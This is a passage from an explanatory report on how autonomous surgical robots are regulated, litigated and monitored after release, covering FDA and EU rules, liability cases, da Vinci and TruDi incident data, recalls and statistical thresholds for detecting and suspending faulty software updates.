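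Shadow deployment, in which the system runs during real care but its output doesn't affect the patient, is more promising. A surgical policy could watch a surgeon remove a gallbladder and record which duct it would have clipped. This would help find wrong choices safely in hundreds of operations. Like tests on recordings, though, it wouldn't show how the robot responds to its own mistakes. The other two options are to have clinicians judge the system's output in real cases and to run a prospective study. For a robot that cuts without confirmation, only a prospective study in which it operates would be enough.

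One of the proposed benchmarks fits surgical robots well. It evaluates AI agents on multi-step tasks, including whether they stop for human approval before irreversible actions. A gallbladder robot would meet this standard if it reliably paused before every clip and cut and the surgeon had enough information to decide whether to approve.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a premarket study tests one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. The consultancy's clients would benefit from the change, but its argument has some merit because rare failures usually appear only in routine use. According to Lenz, the device centre has suggested similar trades before and been reluctant to make them. For a robot that makes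 irreversible cuts, the trade makes sense only if a surgeon confirms each cut while monitoring data are collected, because otherwise the missing evidence would come from injuries to patients.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body, which is an independent organisation appointed by a member state, has to check the manufacturer's evidence before the device goes on sale. Some devices approved under the older rules can stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class.

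The Regulation has four main classes of device: I, IIa, IIb and III. Surgeon-controlled robots are usually below Class III. But one rule puts a treatment device in Class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient, and the rule lists closed-loop systems as an example. A robot that identifies a duct and then clips it seems to meet that description. A manufacturer might argue that recognising anatomy isn't diagnosis. The classification could greatly affect the manufacturer's costs, because Class III devices generally need a clinical investigation in people.

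Predicate creep is also harder in Europe. A manufacturer can use clinical data from an equivalent device, but for Class III it needs a contract giving it access to the other manufacturer's technical documents, and competitors rarely have a reason to sign one.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for AI that is part of a device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs a notified body's approval. Manufacturers must manage risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. They can combine this work with the risk management they already do under ISO 14971.

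The Act also requires manufacturers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

A stop button alone would meet these duties poorly, because a tool can reach a nearby artery before a supervisor reacts. The Act sets no maximum reaction time, so manufacturers and notified bodies will have to decide what "effective" means for each procedure.

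These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028. The European Commission has also proposed that the duties no longer apply directly to medical devices and that any necessary requirements be put into device law instead. Robots already on sale when the duties take effect will have to meet them only if their design later changes significantly.

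### What the technical standards demand

Manufacturers commonly use technical standards to show that they meet the legal requirements. Three are particularly relevant to autonomous robots.

| Standard | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 80601-2-77, on robotic surgical equipment | Protection against electrical and mechanical dangers such as unintended movement, and essential functions that keep working or fail safely | Whether the robot has chosen the right target |
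| IEC TR 60601-4-1, on devices with a degree of autonomy | A description of which functions the machine performs, and attention to autonomy in risk management and design for users | Any pass mark, since it is a technical report giving guidance |
| IEC 62304, on medical software | Planned development, documented requirements, testing, and control of faults and changes | How accurate a trained network has to be |

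IEC 62304 sorts software into three safety classes according to the harm a failure could cause. Class C covers software that could contribute to death or serious injury, and the manufacturer must document a detailed design for each unit and check the code against it. An engineer can do this for a force limit or a safety filter. But a trained network's behaviour comes from millions of parameters that nobody designed individually, so the manufacturer can document the training process but has to rely on tests to show what the network does. A robot that meets all three standards could therefore still make a serious surgical error, such as clipping the wrong duct.

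### Who is liable when a robot cuts the wrong duct?

Suppose that in 2027 a surgical robot mistakes a patient's common bile duct for the cystic duct, then clips and cuts it. A supervising surgeon had confirmed each step on a screen. The patient needs reconstructive surgery and sues the surgeon, the hospital and the robot's manufacturer. No court seems to have decided a case about a surgical robot that learned its behavior from data, so judges would have to apply the ordinary law on medical negligence and defective products.

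The claim against the surgeon would depend on what a reasonably competent surgeon would have done. The robot paused before each clip, so the surgeon had time to look. If the screen showed that nobody had established the critical view of safety, confirming the clip would be hard to defend. The surgeon might point to audits in which most surgeons failed to achieve that view, but common practice isn't always a defence, especially when professional guidelines recommend otherwise. The surgeon's position would be much stronger if the robot had moved to another duct after the confirmation and closed the clip within half a second, because a court should not blame someone for failing to react faster than people can.

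A hospital may have to pay for the negligence of staff it employs. It can also be negligent itself, for instance if it chose an untrained supervisor or ignored the conditions of the robot's approval. A clinic that had one person oversee six Aletta machines would probably struggle to defend itself after an injury, because the FDA allows no more than three per supervisor.

Hospitals can use surgical robots safely only if manufacturers tell them about the risks. *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017) concerned a prostate operation in which the surgeon was using a da Vinci robot for the first time without an experienced colleague supervising. The Washington State Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital that bought the robot as well as the surgeon who used it.

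In the United States, a patient's claim against the manufacturer depends partly on how the robot reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims challenging the safety of a device with premarket approval. The Court had allowed such claims against a 510(k) device in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). As a result, a patient may have fewer ways to sue over a robot that went through the strictest review. Supporters of this rule argue that juries shouldn't overrule the FDA, which has already weighed the device's risks and benefits, while critics respond that the FDA reviews the robot before most of its rare failures have appeared.

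If the claim can proceed, the patient often has to show that a safer design was feasible. A patient could argue this about a robot that paused without showing the evidence for its choice of duct. The same argument would apply to a robot that didn't pause at all, because short checks before every clip and cut would add little time to the operation.

### The EU's new product liability directive

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put a new product liability directive into national law. It covers products that go on sale or into service after that date, so a robot sold in November 2026 would normally fall under the old rules even if it injured someone in 2028. The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

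Proving a defect in a neural network would be difficult for a patient, so the directive shifts some of the burden:

- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has presented a plausible case.
- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a safety law meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
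- If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because the technology is complex, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the patient shows they are likely.

The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. It may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states can restrict this defence. The defence would probably fail here because unusual anatomy is hardly an unforeseeable problem. Researchers have already published tests in which learned policies did badly on gallbladders whose duct and artery had swapped positions.

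Under the directive, the patient can claim the full amount from the manufacturer even if the surgeon's mistake also contributed to the injury. The manufacturer can then try to recover a share from the surgeon or the hospital. This arrangement seems fair to patients, who shouldn't have to work out how two defendants divided control of an instrument.

A hospital that retrains a robot on its own operations without the manufacturer's involvement could also be liable, as a manufacturer, for what the new version does. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into use counts as the manufacturer of the modified product.

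The European Commission proposed a second directive to make it easier to sue people and organisations that use AI negligently, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims against surgeons and hospitals still depend mainly on each country's law.

### What patients must be told

Before an operation, patients have a right to know its important risks and the reasonable alternatives. The UK Supreme Court held in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) that a risk is important if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would. Some US states use a similar test, while others ask what a reasonable doctor would disclose. In Germany, under the ROBODOC ruling, doctors must also tell patients that a new method may have unknown risks.

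Patients may not understand what a robot does unless someone explains it. *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery* (Watkins, Skaggs and Mikhail, 2026) surveyed 116 spine patients at one American centre. Spine robots mainly help surgeons plan and align screws, but 69 percent of the patients thought a robot could perform most or all of the surgery. Of the 15 who had already had a robotic operation, three weren't sure whether a robot had been used. The question was about what a robot could do in general, so the 69 percent figure doesn't mean that most patients had misunderstood their own treatment. Most were well educated, and misunderstandings could be more common among patients with less education.

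When a robot acts by itself, the consent discussion should cover which steps it performs, who will supervise, what happens if it stops, and how often surgeons have had to take over. It should also cover the supervisor's experience. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a jury to hear that a surgeon had not told a patient about his limited experience with a difficult operation. The same reasoning could apply to a surgeon who has removed hundreds of gallbladders by hand but has never supervised a robot doing it.

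Doctors should be equally careful with figures. If a robot causes no serious injuries in 300 operations, the rule of three means the true rate could still be about four times the rate of bile duct injury in ordinary keyhole surgery on older Americans. A patient told only that there were no serious injuries could reasonably conclude that the robot is safer, when nobody yet knows whether it is.

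## What do failures in use reveal?

Failures in use reveal faults that tests before approval missed, such as a cutter head that can come loose or a software update that shows an instrument in the wrong place. They seldom reveal how common a fault is, because nobody counts all the failures or, in many cases, all the operations. Surgical robots controlled by machine learning aren't in routine use, so the evidence comes from surgeon-controlled robots, robots that carry out an approved plan, and software that guides a surgeon's hand.

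### How failures come to light

In the United States, an adverse event report describes an incident in which a device may have contributed to a death or injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots* explains that manufacturers, importers and hospitals must file these reports, while doctors and patients can choose to. The FDA publishes them in a database called MAUDE.

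| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse event reports | New kinds of failure | Often short on detail, with no proof of cause |
| Recalls | A fault the manufacturer accepts, and which units have it | Nothing about faults that nobody has traced |
| Registries | How often an injury happens among all the patients treated | Only the outcomes that staff record |
| Lawsuits | Internal documents and sworn testimony | Slow, and courts may seal the evidence |
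| Device logs | What the robot measured and did | Usually held by the manufacturer, and silent on how the patient fared later |

Following every patient gives a complication rate, which MAUDE can't provide even if every complication is reported, because it doesn't count patients who had no problem. *First Multi-Center All-Comers Study for the Aquablation Procedure* covered men treated with the AquaBeam waterjet outside clinical trials. Surgeons took 14 of them, or 7.9 percent, back to the operating room to control bleeding. One man had a perforated rectum and needed a temporary colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for stool.

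### Fourteen years of da Vinci reports

The best-known study of these reports, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016), is now mainly of historical interest. It used language-processing software to analyse 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, when the da Vinci was the main robot for keyhole surgery. Of these, 8,061 concerned malfunctions, 1,391 injuries, 144 deaths and 1,028 events of another or unstated type. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98 percent of the reports.

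The table shows the main technical problems. Some reports appear in more than one row.

| Problem | Reports | Filed as injuries | Switched to non-robotic surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 38 |
| Electrical sparks or damaged instrument covers | 1,111 | 193 | 18 |
| Instruments moving, switching or failing to respond unexpectedly | 1,078 | 52 | 93 |
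| System errors | 536 | 23 | 330 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 145 |
| Other, such as broken cables | 5,092 | 55 | 62 |

System errors and video problems accounted for about 7 percent of all reports but 59 percent of the switches to non-robotic surgery. In many of these cases, the robot detected a fault and stopped, and a surgeon finished the operation by other means. Sparks caused fewer interruptions but more injuries.

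These categories would fit an autonomous robot badly. The third row includes movements that started without the surgeon's command, which are always faults in a teleoperated robot but are the only kind an autonomous robot makes. If the robot's policy produced a command to clip the wrong duct and the robot carried it out correctly, the person filing the report might classify the event as a malfunction, an injury or a surgeon's mistake.

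### Why report counts don't give a failure rate

The number of reports can rise without the robots getting worse. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that the annual rate averaged about 550 reports per 100,000 operations from 2004 to 2011 and reached about 1,000 in 2013, but the rate of reported injuries and deaths stayed at around 83 per 100,000 from 2007 onwards. They suggest that the jump in reports came partly from a change in how the manufacturer reported broken cables, and partly from publicity about the safety of robotic surgery.

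Many failures never reach the database. Based on its reports, malfunctions occur in 0.46 percent of operations, but hospitals that published their own figures averaged 3 percent. *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) pooled 25 studies covering 3.3 million operations and found malfunctions in 1.0 percent. Malfunctions caused injuries in about one operation in 10,000. The rate of reported injuries is higher because injuries can be reported without evidence that the robot caused them.

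The cause of a reported death is often unknown. Alemzadeh and colleagues read the 86 death reports filed up to 2012 and found no usable explanation in 27 of them. Those who filed the reports attributed another 43 deaths to the inherent risks of surgery, but most of the reports came from companies with an interest in that conclusion.

*Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) is more recent but has the same limits. It found 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025, against an estimated 15.9 million operations. The reports include 55.2 injuries and 3.1 deaths per 100,000 operations, a combined rate about 30 percent below the earlier one. The robots may have become safer, but the mix of operations and reporting habits also changed. The denominators may also differ, because Alemzadeh and colleagues divided by US operations, while 15.9 million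 looks like a worldwide total. Incidents abroad may be less likely to reach a US database.

Hsieh and Huang also found that the reported injury rate for the da Vinci SP, which operates through a single incision, was about 30 times that of the standard X and Xi models. The difference could reflect the robot's design, but also harder operations, less practised surgeons or more diligent reporting. Hsieh and Huang call for registries that follow patients from the start, which could separate these explanations.

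Incident reports can obscure a recurring fault when reporters categorise it differently. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (Rowe and Rowe, 2026) covers all 140 Australian reports on robots and navigation systems for joint replacement from July 2012 to December 2025. In early 2025, 11 reports described the same software fault in the NAVIO/Cori system, which failed to warn surgeons that a planned cut would notch the front of the thigh bone, which can lead to a later fracture. Reporters had filed the 11 under four different categories, so a search for software failures would have found only three of them. Seven arrived on a single day, probably because the company sent them as a batch, and anyone counting reports by date could have mistaken that batch for a sudden failure.

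The narratives were more useful. Nine of the 45 reports on MAKO, a robot arm that holds the surgeon's saw within set limits, described cuts beyond those limits, in some cases 1.5 to 3 millimetres too deep. Eight of the 15 reports on an older navigation system described a result that differed from the display with no error message, so a supervisor who waited for an alarm would have missed all eight. Companies filed 137 of the 140 reports, but Australian hospitals have had to report adverse events themselves since March 2026, which should give a fuller picture and will also increase the number of reports.

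### TruDi: adding AI to a device already on sale

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's sinuses. The sinuses lie close to the brain, the eyes and the carotid arteries, so a small error can be dangerous. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, announced that it had added machine learning to identify parts of the anatomy and calculate a path between two points the surgeon chooses.

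*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, examines what followed. The FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the system's roughly three years on sale before the change, and it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterward. The later reports describe injuries to at least 10 people from late 2021 to November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. One patient leaked fluid from around the brain, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

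Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One of them also claims that Acclarent set a goal of only 80 percent accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, says "there is no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi or its AI and any alleged injury. Reuters could not verify the claims, partly because a court order keeps key records confidential.

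The counts alone don't settle the dispute, because there are no public figures on how often surgeons used TruDi. Reports rose from eight in three years to 100 in about four, so the yearly average increased roughly ninefold. If use had also increased ninefold, the rate per operation would be unchanged. The same surgeon performed both operations in the lawsuits, so the two cases aren't independent evidence about the device. The AI also might not have caused the injuries. Acclarent described it as recognising anatomy and planning paths, whereas most of the injury reports concern the position of instruments, which a different part of the software may calculate.

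The evidence is firmer that a software change caused one such position error. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) covers 141 units on which the displayed tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, could differ from its real position. The FDA attributes the error to a software design change and doesn't mention AI. Hospitals had to stop using the curette with TruDi until they installed a new version. The lawsuits concern operations to widen a sinus with a balloon, so this fault probably doesn't explain those strokes.

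TruDi doesn't move any tools, so a surgeon who sees bone where the screen shows an open passage can stop and look again. A robot that acted on the same estimate would move its tool to the wrong place unless it had a second way to check its position. For such a robot, a wrong position on the screen should count as a serious warning even if no one is hurt, because the next error could misdirect a blade.

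### Recalls of robots that move tools

A US recall can mean correcting a device rather than removing it, so hospitals often keep the device and update it. The FDA uses Class I for the most serious recalls but for the lowest-risk devices.

Two Class I recalls involved robots that could put a tool in the wrong place. ROSA robots position instruments for brain surgery at coordinates that the surgical team enters. In 2019, a software fault in ROSA Brain 3.0 placed the arm incorrectly. Chief Healthcare Executive's *FDA Identifies Robotic Surgery Software Recall as Class I* reports five complaints and one injury. Zimmer Biomet (2019), the manufacturer, had users upgrade to version 3.1. Two years later, it recalled version 3.1 of the software on a related robot, ROSA One, though this may not be the same program as the earlier upgrade. Fierce Biotech's *Zimmer Biomet issues Class I recall Rosa One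 robotic neurosurgery platform* reports that the recalled software could misinterpret coordinates and send a tool to the wrong part of the brain. MassDevice's *FDA issues Class I recall for Zimmer Biomet's Rosa One 3.1 Brain* reports that the recall covered 119 robots in the US, with three complaints and no injuries.

Robots that cut by themselves have had recalls for mechanical faults:

- In 2018 Think Surgical recalled 951 cutters for its bone-milling robot because the head could detach from the shaft, according to RegDataLab's *Z-2605-2018 Class II Terminated* (2018).
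- Some AquaBeam handpieces could develop an internal leak. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1110-2019* notes that the robot detects this fault, disables the handpiece and alerts the user, although the surgeon may then be unable to finish the procedure.
- FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall AQUABEAM Handpiece* (2021) covers 608 handpieces whose tip could come off inside the patient. The FDA gives the cause as poor control of a change to a component.

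None of these recalls involved a robot choosing the wrong tissue. This is partly reassuring, but a clinician sets the target for both machines, so a wrong target would probably count as the clinician's error and not lead to a recall. Muscle injuries from ROBODOC surgery led to lawsuits even though the robot could follow its plan correctly. The recalls show that a small change to an approved product can introduce a new danger, as happened with TruDi's software and AquaBeam's component.

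AI devices also tend to be recalled early. Tuoi Tre News cites researchers who linked 60 such devices to 182 recalls, 43 percent of which came within a year of authorisation. That was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Many of the devices were presumably not used on a large and varied group of patients until after they went on sale.

### What to record for every case

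A hospital can't investigate a wrong cut properly if all it has is a paragraph written afterwards. For each operation, an autonomous surgical robot should save:

- the video the policy received, with the robot's movements and forces on the same clock;
- the policy's commands, both before and after any safety filter changed them;
- the software version, and the models of camera and instrument;
- every alarm, pause and takeover, with the surgeon's reason;
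- the patient's relevant anatomy and disease, and any injury found later.

With this record, investigators could rerun the policy on the same images and find out whether the mistake came from the camera, the policy or the motors.

Companies shouldn't be the only ones able to read these records. The Reuters investigation found at least 16 reports of Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors missing abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one event, but it declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case. The company may be right, but outsiders can't check. The FDA may also be less able to check, since about 15 of the 40 scientists in its main unit for assessing medical AI were laid off or left in early 2025.

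### Near misses, takeovers and drift

Takeovers and near misses are much more common than injuries, so they give earlier warning. If surgeons usually take over from the robot in one operation in 50 and the rate rises to one in 25, something has changed, even if no patient has been harmed. But the rate may fall only because surgeons have become complacent, so someone also has to review operations in which nobody intervened.

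The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI devices suggests that clinicians periodically review a sample of cases (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). A random sample works well for common problems but can miss rare ones. If a robot approaches the wrong duct in one operation in 250, a random sample of 100 videos has only a 33 percent chance of including at least one such case (1 − 0.996^100). Reviewers should therefore also watch every case with a takeover, an alarm or a complication.

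Drift is a gradual or sudden change in performance after release. Detecting it means watching for changes in inputs and outputs, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. For a surgical robot, the inputs include the brightness and colour of the images, the shape of the instruments, and how many patients have severe inflammation. The outputs include the forces used, the time taken and the number of attempts per clip. If the robot starts needing two attempts at most clips after a hospital buys a new endoscope, a team tracking these measures can act within days.

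The FDA's paper also mentions repeating the benchmark tests periodically. This would catch a harmful software update but not a problem caused by the hospital's new cameras, because an unchanged policy will score about the same on unchanged recordings. The test set needs recent local cases, and the robot should repeat a physical test on a phantom whenever a camera or instrument changes.

### How many cases does it take to notice a doubling?

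Suppose an autonomous robot removes gallbladders and injures the bile duct in 0.23 percent of patients, the rate for ordinary keyhole surgery in the Medicare study. After an update, the true rate doubles to 0.46 percent. A registry records every injury, and the people running it have to distinguish a real change from chance.

Over 4,000 operations, the expected number of injuries is 9.2 at the old rate and 18.4 at the new one. The actual number varies around these averages, roughly following a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. If the registry raises an alarm at 15 injuries, the results are:

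| True injury rate | Expected injuries in 4,000 operations | Chance of 15 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23% (unchanged) | 9.2 | 5% |
| 0.46% (doubled) | 18.4 | 82% |

The registry can act as soon as the fifteenth injury occurs, without waiting for the last case. At the doubled rate, that happens after about 3,300 operations on average (15 ÷ 0.0046). By then, about seven more patients have been injured than at the old rate. A hospital that did 200 of these operations a year would need more than 16 years to reach 3,300 alone, but 40 such hospitals sharing data would need about five months.

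The number of cases needed is roughly 9.2 divided by the usual rate, so common events reveal a change much sooner:

| Event | Usual rate | Cases needed to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by the surgeon (invented rate) | 2% | 460 |
| Bile duct injury | 0.23% | 4,000 |
| Any injury, at the rate reported for the da Vinci | 0.055% | 16,700 |

These figures assume that hospitals record every event. If they recorded only half of the bile duct injuries, the registry would need 8,000 operations. If a publicity campaign then raised the recorded share from half to all, the count would double even though the number of injuries had not changed. Injuries that appear late add further delay.

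### When to suspend use

Waiting for 15 injuries in a registry is far too slow if an update makes the robot much more dangerous. Hospitals could add a stricter rule after each update, such as suspending the new version if three of its first 200 patients have a bile duct injury. This rule would suspend a version with the usual injury rate about 1 percent of the time. It would catch a tenfold increase 84 percent of the time but a doubling only 7 percent of the time, so hospitals need both rules.

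Some events should also suspend use of the robot after a single case, such as cutting a duct that the surgeon had not approved or moving after a stop command. The suspension should cover every hospital with the same software, because they all have the same fault. Unlike a surgeon's bad habit, which affects only that surgeon's patients, a bad update can reach hundreds of operating rooms overnight. The manufacturer should agree to these rules before release, when it doesn't yet have a failing product to defend. Before use resumes, it should have to reproduce the failure and show that the new version avoids it.

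The right threshold for suspending a robot depends on what care patients would get without it. Hospitals can suspend a gallbladder robot with little harm to patients, but should tolerate more uncertainty before switching off a stroke robot where no specialist is available.
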